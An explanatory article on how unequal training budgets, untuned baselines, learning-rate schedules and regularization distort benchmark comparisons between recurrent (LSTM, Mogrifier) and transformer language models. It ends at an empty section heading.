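# How unequal training budgets and untuned baselines distort comparisons between recurrent and transformer language models

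## What is compared, and how the scores work

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting one token at a time (a word, part of a word or a single character) from the tokens before it. Recurrent neural networks, especially the long short-term memory network (LSTM) that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, were the standard choice until researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. Researchers compare the two architectures by training a model of each kind on the same text and measuring how well it predicts other text from the same source. The scores depend on the architecture, but also on how long each model trained, how many settings its developers tried and which scoring rules they used. These often differ between the models being compared.

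On NLP-progress' *Language modeling* page, a public leaderboard, the ranking of recurrent and transformer models changes with the dataset. On the small Penn Treebank corpus, a recurrent model from 2022 beats Transformer-XL, a common transformer reference point, with a perplexity of 47.9 against 54.5 (lower is better). On WikiText-103, which has about a hundred times more training text, a larger Transformer-XL scores 18.3 and a plain LSTM from 2018 scores 36.4. Recurrent models may suit small datasets and transformers large ones, or the 2022 recurrent model may have received more care than the LSTM, which came from a different team. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

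### How each architecture uses earlier text

Both architectures break the probability of a text into a chain of predictions:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights (its learned numbers, or parameters) so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Recurrent and transformer models differ in how they use earlier tokens to make the prediction.

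An LSTM reads the text in order and carries two vectors of fixed size from one position to the next: a cell state $c$, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state $h$, from which it makes the prediction. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, write the update at position $t$, with $x_t$ as the current input, in this form:

$$f_t,\; i_t,\; o_t=\sigma(\text{Linear}([x_t,h_{t-1}])),\qquad \tilde c_t=\tanh(\text{Linear}([x_t,h_{t-1}]))$$

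$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Each of the four quantities in the first line has its own weights. The function $\sigma$ maps numbers to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps them to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The forget gate $f$ sets what fraction of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde c$ is added, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory passes into $h$. If a forget gate stays at 0.9, a stored value shrinks to about 35% of its size after ten tokens. At 0.99, the same shrinkage takes about a hundred tokens.

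Everything an LSTM retains from earlier text has to fit in those two vectors. During training, the state passes from one stretch of text to the next, but developers use truncated backpropagation through time, which cuts off the gradient (the quantity that sets how each weight changes) after a few dozen to a few hundred tokens. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that a word-level LSTM effectively uses only about 200 tokens of context, and that word order matters only within the last 50 or so.

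A transformer has no running state. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, each position computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well the two match. A softmax function turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

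$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each key vector has $d_k$ entries, and dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them from growing so large that learning stalls. The model sets each position's dot products with later positions to minus infinity, which makes those attention weights zero and stops the position from using the tokens it has to predict. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model adds a code for each position to the input.

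In this simple form, a transformer can use only the text inside its window. Al-Rfou and colleagues used windows of 512 characters and passed nothing from one window to the next. Their best model's error on the text8 benchmark fell from 1.34 to 1.13 bits per character as they widened the context from 32 characters to 512. *Transformer-XL* (2019) relaxed this limit by letting each segment attend to stored states from earlier segments.

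LSTMs train slowly on graphics processors mainly because much of their work must be done in sequence. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a machine can compute the input vectors for all positions at once, but it needs each hidden state before it can compute the next. Vaswani and colleagues report that the number of consecutive steps grows in proportion to the text length $n$ for a recurrent layer and stays constant for attention. Total arithmetic per layer grows as $n\cdot d^2$ for the recurrent layer and as $n^2\cdot d$ for attention, where $d$ is the width of the vectors. With $n$ and $d$ both at 512, the two totals are equal up to constant factors, yet the recurrent layer still needs 512 consecutive steps. As Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) point out in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, it can keep the processor busy only by working on many texts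 in parallel. An LSTM therefore tends to make fewer passes through the text in an hour of training than a transformer does.

The $h_{t-1}$ inside the gates prevents parallel training across time steps. Feng and colleagues removed it, so the gates depend only on the current input and the memory update becomes $v_t=a_t v_{t-1}+b_t$, where every $a_t$ and $b_t$ can be computed in advance. Two such updates in a row combine into one update of the same form. A parallel scan can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and compute every state in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Comparisons in 2026 mostly involve linear recurrent models of this kind and stacks that mix their layers with attention layers. These models avoid much of the LSTM's speed disadvantage, but researchers must still tune each one and choose a training length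 and a scoring rule, so the same distortions can arise.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per character

The basic score is the average loss per token. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and the average is 1.386.

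Word-level papers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss:

$$\text{PPL}=e^{L}$$

In the example, the perplexity is 4, so the model did as well as one that gave equal probability to four words at each step. *The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) derives the general result that a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $M$ words has a perplexity of $M$. On Penn Treebank, which has a 10,000-word vocabulary, such a model would have a perplexity of 10,000.

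Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so differences in perplexity are easy to misread. A drop from 60 to 59 lowers the loss by 0.017, while a drop from 20 to 19 lowers it by 0.051, three times as much. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if both split the text into the same tokens.

Character-level papers report bits per character (bpc), which is the same average loss with logarithms to base 2:

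$$\text{bpc}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})=\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

If a model gives four successive characters probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, encoding them takes 1, 1, 2 and 1 bits, and the score is the average, 1.25 bits per character (bpc). Differences that look tiny in bpc can be substantial. On the enwik8 leaderboard, a 12-layer Transformer-XL with 41 million parameters scores 1.06, and a 24-layer version with nearly seven times as many parameters scores 0.99.

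### The benchmarks

Most of the older comparisons use six datasets, three word-level and three character-level. The sizes below come from *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the two WikiText datasets; from the 2018 analysis by Merity, Keskar and Socher; and, for text8, from Al-Rfou and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Training tokens | Validation tokens | Test tokens | Vocabulary |
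|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (words) | 929,590 | 73,761 | 82,431 | 10,000 |
| WikiText-2 (words) | 2,088,628 | 217,646 | 245,569 | 33,278 |
| WikiText-103 (words) | 103,227,021 | 217,646 | 245,569 | 267,735 |
| Penn Treebank (characters) | 5.01 million | 393,000 | 442,000 | 51 |
| enwik8 (bytes) | 90 million | 5 million | 5 million | 205 |
| text8 (characters) | 90 million | 5 million | 5 million | 27 |

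Penn Treebank consists of Wall Street Journal articles that Mikolov and colleagues heavily simplified. They lowercased the words, removed the punctuation, replaced numbers with the letter N, and replaced every word outside the 10,000 most frequent with a placeholder in angle brackets. The character-level version spells out this same text, including the placeholder. Because no other word contains angle brackets, a good model should predict the rest of the placeholder correctly once the opening bracket appears, as Merity and colleagues noted in 2018.

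The WikiText sets draw on Wikipedia articles that editors have rated "Good" or "Featured", and they keep capitals, punctuation and numbers. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share their validation and test articles, but their perplexities are not comparable because WikiText-2 has a smaller vocabulary and replaces 2.6% of its words with the placeholder for unknown words, compared with 0.4% in WikiText-103.

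According to Mahoney's *About the Test Data*, enwik8 is the first 100,000,000 bytes of the English Wikipedia dump of 3 March 2006, with all the markup, links and foreign scripts left in. Al-Rfou and colleagues point out that the "bits per character" in enwik8 papers are really bits per byte, since some characters take several bytes. The file comes from a compression contest. Compression and language modeling are closely related, because a good predictor can be used to store likely symbols in few bits. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page lists a 2017 entry that compressed enwik8 to 15,284,944 bytes including the decompressor, or 1.22 bits per byte. That figure covers the whole file, whereas language-model papers score only the last 5 million bytes.

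To make text8, Mahoney reduced the same dump to the letters a to z and single spaces, with digits spelled out as words. Cleaning shrinks enwik8 to about 74% of its size, so text8's 100 million characters come from a longer stretch of the dump. Mahoney quotes estimates of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for English in this alphabet. Shannon, and later Cover and King, derived these estimates from how well people guess the next letter.

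### From a training run to a reported score

Developers fit a model's weights on the dataset's training text. They use the validation text to choose between settings and to decide when to stop training, and then score the chosen model on the test text.

An epoch is one pass through the training text. Some papers sample random stretches of text and count steps instead, which can be converted to epochs. Al-Rfou and colleagues processed 16 sequences of 512 characters per step, so about 11,000 steps cover as many characters as text8's training set holds. They got their best model after roughly 2.5 million steps, equivalent to nearly 230 epochs.

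Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training. Those tuned by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* included the learning rate (the size of each weight update), the share of parameters used for input vectors, the weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero) and several dropout rates. Dropout sets a random share of the values inside the network to zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training text. In a recurrent model, it can be applied to the inputs, between layers, to the outputs and to the state carried from one token to the next, each with its own rate. The right rate depends on the model's size relative to its data. Al-Rfou and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.55 to train a model with 235 million parameters on text8's 90 million characters,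 and 0.2 for a version with 44 million parameters.

Early stopping ends a training run when the validation score stops improving. In 2016, Merity and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever validation perplexity got worse, and stopped after three epochs without improvement or after 64 epochs, whichever came first. Al-Rfou and colleagues instead saved the weights about every 10,000 steps and kept the version with the best validation score. A fixed cap on training length can end a run while the model is still improving.

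Two runs with the same hyperparameters still give different scores. The seed fixes random choices such as the starting weights, and when Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds, scores varied by about 0.4 perplexity on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. Reusing the same seed hardly reduced the variation, because the graphics processor adds numbers in a varying order and so rounds them differently. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 is a robust difference for models trained this way on these datasets. They also found that the validation scores picked by their search were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, so any score that is the best of many is partly luck. Character-level scores also vary with the seed. *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers* (2019) tested a rearranged transformer whose text8 result fell within the ordinary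 model's seed variation.

### What an observed gap contains

It helps to write the gap between a recurrent model $R$ and a transformer $T$ as a sum. The scores $s$ should be losses or bits per character, because contributions add up on those scales and multiply in perplexity:

$$s_R-s_T=(b_R-b_T)+(u_R-u_T)+(\ell_R-\ell_T)+(r_R-r_T)+(\varepsilon_R-\varepsilon_T)$$

The term $b$ is the best score the model can reach at its size, with its own best settings and enough training. The tuning shortfall $u$ is how much worse settings hurt the score, and $\ell$ is how much stopping training too soon hurts it. The term $r$ is the effect of the scoring rule, for example when only one model uses dynamic evaluation, which keeps updating the weights on test text the model has already predicted, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Most readers want to know $b_R-b_T$, but a results table reports only each model's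 total.

Nobody observes $b$ directly. Apart from noise and scoring rules, any measured score is an upper limit on $b$, since more tuning or training might still lower the loss. Too little tuning or training can therefore only make a model look worse, and the model that gets less effort has a score further above its $b$.

With invented numbers, in bits per character, a true tie can turn into a clear win:

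| | LSTM | Transformer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tuning shortfall | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Training-length shortfall | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Effect of scoring rule | 0.000 | −0.010 | 0.010 |
| Noise | 0.003 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| Reported score | 1.073 | 1.008 | 0.065 |

A paper with these results would report that the transformer wins by 0.065, nearly the difference between the 12-layer and 24-layer Transformer-XL on enwik8. No single distortion in the table is larger than 0.03, but all of them happen to favor the transformer. The two models are actually tied, and the LSTM would have appeared to win if it had received the extra effort instead.

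The terms can also interact, because the best settings depend on how long the model trains. Suppose better settings alone would improve the invented LSTM by 0.03, and longer training alone would improve it by 0.02 because the old dropout rate suits a short run. Doing both might still gain 0.07. The split then depends on which change the researcher makes first, and neither order is wrong. A researcher who improves the settings first would attribute 0.04 to longer training, and one who lengthens the run first would attribute 0.02 to it.

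Something similar happens in real experiments. In *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language*, Melis (2022) tried averaging predictions over several random dropout patterns at each training step. Early in training, using one pattern per step and taking more steps made faster progress for the same total number of patterns. Late in training on the smaller datasets, averaging gave better validation perplexity, so a short trial would have picked the wrong method for a long run.

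Melis also broke down a measured gap between two versions of the Mogrifier LSTM, a recurrent design in which the input and the previous state rescale each other before each update. On enwik8, with 48 million parameters, the 2019 version scored 1.135 bpc on the validation text and the new version scored 1.060. Melis attributed about 0.035 of the improvement to training for 200 epochs instead of 29, another 0.016 to new connections between layers and different starting values for the forget gates, and 0.022 to a redesigned cell. By these estimates, which were made partly by subtraction, longer training accounts for nearly half of the gain.

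## Training length: how the number of epochs moves a score

Models in a results table have rarely trained for the same length of time, and this can have a large effect on their scores. Melis attributed a 0.035 bpc improvement on enwik8 to the Mogrifier's extra epochs. That is about three times the gap that then remained between the best version of the Mogrifier and a Transformer-XL of similar size.

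### From 29 epochs to 200

In *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019), Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom trained four-layer models on enwik8 for 29 epochs. Al-Rfou and colleagues had already trained their text8 transformer for about eight times as many. In 2022 Melis returned to the Mogrifier to see how much it would improve with more resources, arguing that slow, unfashionable models are easy to underestimate. This time he trained six-layer models on enwik8 for 200 epochs. Each run took so long that he stopped using the 2019 paper's automatic tuner and chose the settings from 60 random candidates.

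One version kept the LSTM's cell, and another used a redesigned cell that computes the forget gate from the proposed memory update instead of computing the two in parallel. The redesign made training 10% to 30% slower, but the new cell still scored better when both versions trained for the same number of hours. The table shows both versions' test scores at 48 million parameters, without dynamic evaluation, alongside the 1.06 scored by a 41-million-parameter Transformer-XL.

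| Recurrent model | Layers | Epochs | Test score (bpc) | Gap to Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mogrifier LSTM, 2019 | 4 | 29 | 1.146 | 0.086 |
| Mogrifier LSTM, 2022 | 6 | 200 | 1.094 | 0.034 |
| Mogrifier with redesigned cell, 2022 | 6 | 200 | 1.071 | 0.011 |

In 2019 the transformer's lead was larger than the difference between the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of Transformer-XL. By 2022 it had nearly disappeared. Transformer-XL's published score has only two decimals, so the remaining gap could be anywhere from about 0.006 to 0.016. The gap between the larger models shrank too. The 96-million-parameter Mogrifiers trailed an 88-million-parameter Transformer-XL, which scored 1.03, by 0.092, then 0.042, then 0.012.

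Melis estimated the effect of longer training at 0.035 on validation scores. If the effect is the same on the test text, longer training alone would have cut the first gap from 0.086 to about 0.051. If Melis had instead made every other improvement but stopped at 29 epochs, the best model would have scored about 1.106 and trailed by 0.046, and most readers would have taken that as a clear win for the transformer.

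The breakdown doesn't fully separate the effects, though, because it has no entry for the move from four layers to six. The 0.016 for the forget gates' starting values and the new residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running sum, is what was left after subtracting the effect of longer training, so it also includes any benefit from depth. Depth may also have inflated the 0.035, since a deeper network could need more epochs to reach its best score. Some other changes probably matter less, because Melis found no discernible effect on the final scores from the new optimizer or from a longer gradient window. The Transformer-XL score comes from its original paper, so nobody revisited that model in the same way.

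Melis also thought the new models could still improve, and roughly estimated that choosing settings at random, stopping at 200 epochs and using a single dropout pattern per step had together added 0.015 to 0.03 bpc. Subtracting that from the best score gives 1.041 to 1.056 bpc, slightly better than the small Transformer-XL.

Even with further effort, the redesigned Mogrifier would not have matched the best small transformer. *Longformer* (2020) reports 1.00 on enwik8 for a 41-million-parameter transformer in which each position attends only to a window of nearby positions. The Mogrifier's score was 0.071 worse, and Melis thought further effort might recover less than half of that gap. Longer training therefore removed much of the recurrent model's deficit against one transformer but left it well behind another.

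### Why a checkpoint from the middle of a run understates a model

Comparing the model saved at epoch 29 of the long run with the final model would usually exaggerate the benefit of training longer, because the learning rate would not yet have fallen to its final value at epoch 29.

Large weight updates help a model improve early in training, but they also keep the weights bouncing around a good solution without settling into it. Developers therefore make the updates smaller towards the end of training by lowering the learning rate, and the loss often drops sharply. A checkpoint saved before the learning rate is lowered scores worse than a run of the same length whose schedule was planned to end at that point.

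Many large transformers use a cosine schedule, which takes the learning rate from its peak $\eta_{\max}$ down to about a tenth of it. Leaving out the short warm-up at the start, the rate at step $n$ of a run with $N$ planned steps is

$$\eta(n)=\eta_{\max}\left[0.1+0.45\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi n}{N}\right)\right]$$

At epoch 100, the learning rate in a run planned for 200 epochs is still 55% of its peak, while in a run planned for 100 epochs it has fallen to 10%. Both models have trained on the same amount of text, but only the second has had the chance to settle at a low learning rate.

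*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that, for transformers, the best perplexity at each step count tested came from the cosine run whose schedule ended at that step. This confirmed an earlier finding by Hoffmann and colleagues, and *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) derives the same optimum from a theoretical bound. Extending a finished run is no fairer than cutting one short, because the final learning rate is too low for much further progress and raising it again makes the loss spike.

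The bias can go against either architecture. Suppose an LSTM is trained for 100 epochs and a transformer for 200. A researcher who tries to equalize them by using the transformer's checkpoint from epoch 100 is comparing a completed run with a half-completed one, which handicaps the transformer.

Rankings can also reverse during training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared optimizers on transformers with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and found that loss curves could cross several times while the learning rate was falling. They recommend comparing models only at the end of training. They varied the optimizer, not the architecture, but I expect the problem to be at least as bad for two architectures that learn at different speeds.

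One way to get comparable scores at several training lengths is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training* found that a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine schedule for a 210-million-parameter transformer. A cooldown can start from any saved checkpoint, so scores at extra lengths take little additional training. Scores at 50, 100 and 200 epochs would take three cosine runs, or 350 epochs in total. With cooldowns, they would take one 200-epoch run and two branches of 10 and 20 epochs, or 230 in total. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) cites comparable checkpoints as a reason for using this kind of schedule in a large production run.

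The other way is to average the weights from many recent steps, which cancels much of the bouncing without lowering the learning rate. The 2019 Mogrifier runs used averaging, but switched it on only when the validation score stalled or 80% of the training time had passed, whichever came first. Melis (2022) points out in *Two-Tailed Averaging* that the score drops suddenly when averaging starts, and that the loss before then is a poor guide to the model's final score.

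Two-tailed averaging removes the need to choose when to start averaging the weights. It keeps a short and a long running average and scores both on the validation text at regular intervals. Once the short average does at least as well as the long one, the algorithm replaces the long average with the short one and starts a new short average. This makes a reasonably good average available throughout training.

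This let Melis estimate the 29-epoch score from a 200-epoch run. Choosing the settings at random also helped, because an automatic tuner would have favoured settings that suit long runs in its later trials. The fair comparison is still between the best of the 60 candidates at epoch 29 and the best at epoch 200. Following only the eventual winner could overstate the benefit of the extra epochs, because another candidate may have been ahead at epoch 29.

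### Short training and unequal training

The 2017 study by Melis and colleagues contains an earlier case of unequal training, between two recurrent designs. Its enwik8 runs stopped at 14 epochs, about a tenth of the training that Zilly and colleagues had given their recurrent highway network, which applies several processing steps to each token. The published highway network scored 1.27 with 46 million parameters. The LSTM scored 1.30 at about the same size, so the LSTM appeared to be the weaker design.

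But the study also trained its own highway network for 14 epochs, and that network scored 1.30 too, so the LSTM was no longer behind when both had equal training. The shorter training probably explains most of why the retrained highway network scored 0.03 worse than the original, although it also used five processing steps per token instead of ten.

The same group's plain four-layer LSTM, with 46 to 48 million parameters, improved from 1.30 in the 2017 study to 1.195 in the 2019 one. That change is larger than the 0.086 gap between the 2019 Mogrifier and Transformer-XL. Training increased from 14 epochs to 29, but the gradient window also grew from 50 characters to 500, and Melis and colleagues suspected in 2019 that windows of 50 had held back earlier character-level LSTMs. The two scores alone don't show how much each change contributed.

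Short training does less harm when both models get it. To save computation in one set of Penn Treebank experiments, the 2019 study cut training from 964 epochs to 145 and the gradient window from 70 tokens to 35, and tuned both models again under the shorter schedule. Validation perplexity rose from 52.1 to 54.1 for the Mogrifier and from 55.8 to 57.5 for the plain LSTM. Pairing the four scores in every possible way gives the following leads for the Mogrifier, in perplexity points:

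| | Mogrifier, 964 epochs (52.1) | Mogrifier, 145 epochs (54.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **LSTM, 964 epochs (55.8)** | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| **LSTM, 145 epochs (57.5)** | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Cutting 85% of the epochs from both models changed the lead only from 3.7 to 3.4, a difference small enough that it could be noise. Cutting them from only one model would have lowered the lead to 1.7 or raised it to 5.4, depending on which model was trained for less time.

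The shortfalls cancelled here because the two models are similar and lose about the same amount from a short run. A recurrent model and a transformer might lose different amounts. Some abilities also develop late in training. The Longformer needed many weight updates to learn local context before it could use longer context, so its developers trained it in five phases with growing attention windows. They tested design choices after only 150,000 steps of the first phase, when the variants differed by 0.01 to 0.03 bpc and the best scored 1.20 on text8's validation text. The finished model reached 1.04. *Longformer* warns in a footnote that the ranking at 150,000 steps will not agree with the final ranking. Equal short runs are therefore reasonable for comparing variants of one design but much riskier for comparing architectures.

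### What an epoch leaves out

Whether two models received equal training also depends on the unit used to measure it. The 2022 Mogrifier trained on Penn Treebank for about 400 epochs, less than half the 964 used in 2019, and still improved the validation perplexity from 52.1 to 49.9. However, at each step the 2022 model averaged its predictions over eight random dropout patterns, each of which requires its own pass through the network. Its batches also held 128 sequences instead of 64, which halved the number of weight updates per epoch.

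| Penn Treebank training | 2019 | 2022 | 2022 relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 964 | about 400 | 0.4 times |
| Weight updates | about 200,000 | about 41,000 | 0.2 times |
| Tokens processed, counting every dropout pattern | 0.9 billion | 3.0 billion | 3.3 times |

The newer model trained for a fifth as long as the older one or more than three times as long, depending on the unit used to measure training length. Melis attributes the improvement mostly to faster convergence with several dropout patterns, so the extra computation within each step seems to have mattered more than the number of epochs.

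On enwik8, by contrast, the number of updates grew more than the number of epochs. Going from 29 epochs to 200 multiplied the amount of text processed by about seven. The newer runs also used gradient windows of 256 characters instead of 500, so they made more updates per epoch, and the total number of updates grew more than thirteenfold. A paper that reports only epochs omits this difference.

### Repeated text and regularization

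An epoch's value also depends on how often the model has already read the text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this for transformers. They trained a model for several epochs on $U$ tokens, so that it read $D$ tokens in total, and then found the amount of fresh text, $U_{\text{eq}}$, that would have produced the same loss in a single pass. The value of a repeated token is

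$$\eta=\frac{U_{\text{eq}}-U}{D-U}$$

Here $\eta$ is the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one, not the learning rate. If two passes over a billion tokens work as well as one pass over 1.9 billion, $\eta$ is 0.9. In the main experiments, tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to ten epochs, depending on how much training each parameter received. With a fixed amount of text, the best number of epochs dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

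Those counts are far below the 200 epochs that still helped the Mogrifier on enwik8. Much of the difference probably comes from regularization, methods such as dropout and weight decay that reduce how much a model memorizes its training text. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and the useful number of epochs depends heavily on the recipe.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained transformers repeatedly on the same billion tokens and found that the best number of epochs depended on the rest of the training recipe. For a model with 153 million parameters, it rose from 40 to 112 after tuning the batch size, and to 240 after further changes, including regrouping the documents into new sequences at every epoch and applying weight decay to the word vectors. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it rose from 8 to 20 to 32. Validation loss improved each time.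 A researcher who tested the smaller model only with the first recipe would have concluded that training beyond 40 epochs was useless.

The reverse mistake is to choose the regularization in a short run and keep it for a long one. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary transformers gained nothing from weight decay in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, and converged faster without it. In 96 passes over one billion tokens, however, removing weight decay made the validation loss much worse. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), making weight decay ten times stronger cut the fitted overfitting coefficient by about 70% and raised the optimal number of epochs.

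Poor regularization can also reverse the ranking of models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained transformers for multiple epochs on 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with it the larger model did better.

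The same problem appears in comparisons between diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, and ordinary models, which predict the next token. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models did better when both were trained for many epochs on a small dataset. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this result with 257-million-parameter models. With a weight decay of 0.1 for both, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's 3.42. (The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so these results don't show that the ordinary model is better.) Xu and colleagues conclude that the original gap came largely from too little regularization of the ordinary model, which needed much more weight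 decay than the diffusion model.

None of these experiments included an LSTM, but the same thing could easily happen between a recurrent model and a transformer. Training both for 200 epochs with the same dropout rate and weight decay would favor whichever model those settings suit better. It is fairer to tune the number of epochs and the regularization jointly for each model.

LSTMs may have another disadvantage when trained for several epochs. A model that carries its state from one stretch of text to the next has to read the stretches in order, so its developers can't shuffle them freely between epochs. In Min's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter transformer, repeating the sequences in a fixed order instead of shuffling them raised the best validation loss by 0.034 with small batches and by 0.081 with large ones. If a fixed order raises an LSTM's loss by a similar amount, training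 it for as many epochs as a transformer would still leave it at a disadvantage.

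## Untuned baselines: what happens when only one side gets its best settings

Two models can train for the same number of epochs but receive very different amounts of tuning. Researchers run a new model many times during development, and they tune it each time they keep a change because it improved the validation score. They often run the baseline only once, with settings from an older paper. The baseline then falls further short of its best possible score than the new model does, and the results table makes this difference look like an effect of architecture.

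Tuning only one side usually favors the newer architecture. In the late 2010s this tended to put the LSTM at a disadvantage, first against more elaborate recurrent designs and then against transformers. Papers that propose linear recurrent models now use the transformer as a baseline, so uneven tuning may now disadvantage the transformer.

### Three recurrent designs under one tuner

In 2017, Melis and colleagues tuned three recurrent designs with the same procedure: the plain LSTM, the recurrent highway network and the NAS cell, which Zoph and Le's automated search had picked from thousands of candidates for its score on Penn Treebank. Both newer designs had better published scores than the LSTM.

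On the word-level datasets, every model had to fit a fixed budget of 10 or 24 million parameters. The tuner set how many of these went to the word vectors and how many to the recurrent layers. It tuned six hyperparameters in all, or seven for LSTMs with several layers.

The tuner was Vizier, Google's internal service for this kind of search. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, which is a statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the settings with the largest expected improvement:

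$$\text{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; s^*-s(x))\right]$$

Here $s^*$ is the best validation score so far and $s(x)$ is the predicted score with settings $x$, where lower is better. Settings can rank highly because their predicted score is good, or because the prediction is so uncertain that a very good score remains possible. For a four-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters, the search took about 1,500 trials.

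The table compares test perplexities on Penn Treebank before and after this tuning. The published LSTM score is the best earlier result that Melis and colleagues list for a model of roughly the same size, excluding an LSTM that another team developed at the same time.

| Design | Published | Retuned, 10M parameters | Retuned, 24M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28M) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24M) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
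| NAS cell | 64.0 (25M) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

After retuning, the LSTM went from last place to first. A single-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters beat the published 24-million-parameter highway network by 5.8 points. Retuning improved the highway network too, and its 10-million-parameter version beat the published 24-million-parameter one. But at the larger size, the LSTM went from trailing the highway network by 3.6 points to leading it by 3.9.

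The LSTM's loss fell by 0.169 and the highway network's by 0.050. The LSTM therefore gained about 0.12 on the highway network, more than twice its original deficit of 0.054. Some of this gain came from changes to the model, because the retuned LSTMs had extra connections between layers and could use a projection to save parameters on word vectors. The projection alone improved some of the shallow models by 2 to 5 points.

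Melis and colleagues think the LSTM most likely gained so much more because the highway network's developers had already tuned their model more extensively, which they call nearly unavoidable during development. The NAS cell also had less to gain because Zoph and Le had already run a grid search with similar regularization. Melis and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that their own setup somehow favors LSTMs.

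There are some grounds for that worry. The comparison covered LSTMs with one, two and four layers, but highway networks only with five processing steps per token (the published one had ten) and the NAS cell only with one layer. The main search also missed the highway network's best score, since replacing one form of dropout on its state with another lowered its perplexity from 62.2 to 61.0.

Melis and colleagues also modified the winning LSTM, capping its input gate so that the shares of old memory kept and new memory added never sum to more than one. With ordinary gates, the four-layer LSTM scored 61.3 instead of 58.3, only 0.9 better than the highway network. But a one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters and ordinary gates scored 58.9, so the LSTM's lead over the highway network doesn't depend on the cap. The lead also seems too large for the uneven choice of depths to explain.

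The LSTM's lead over the NAS cell is less secure. With one layer and 24 million parameters each, the two reached perplexities of 59.5 and 59.7, a difference well below the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues treat as robust.

That threshold has to account for both the variation between reruns and the finite size of the validation and test texts. The usual way to estimate the effect of finite samples is to resample the test data, but a continuous text doesn't consist of independent examples. They instead measured how much the gap between validation and test scores varied, and estimated the contribution at 0.12 on Penn Treebank and 0.3 on WikiText-2. They didn't account for any remaining error in the tuner's search, apart from running it until the scores seemed to stop improving.

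A long search also picks up some lucky runs, as the 2017 reruns showed. Melis and colleagues found a larger effect when they repeated the check for the LSTM in their 2019 study. Reruns on Penn Treebank had a standard deviation of only about 0.2, but their average was about 0.7 points worse than the tuner's best run. Much of this luck should cancel if both models have had long searches. But if a researcher compares the best of many runs of a new model with a single baseline run, luck alone could add more than half a point to the new model's lead.

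### Settings borrowed from another dataset

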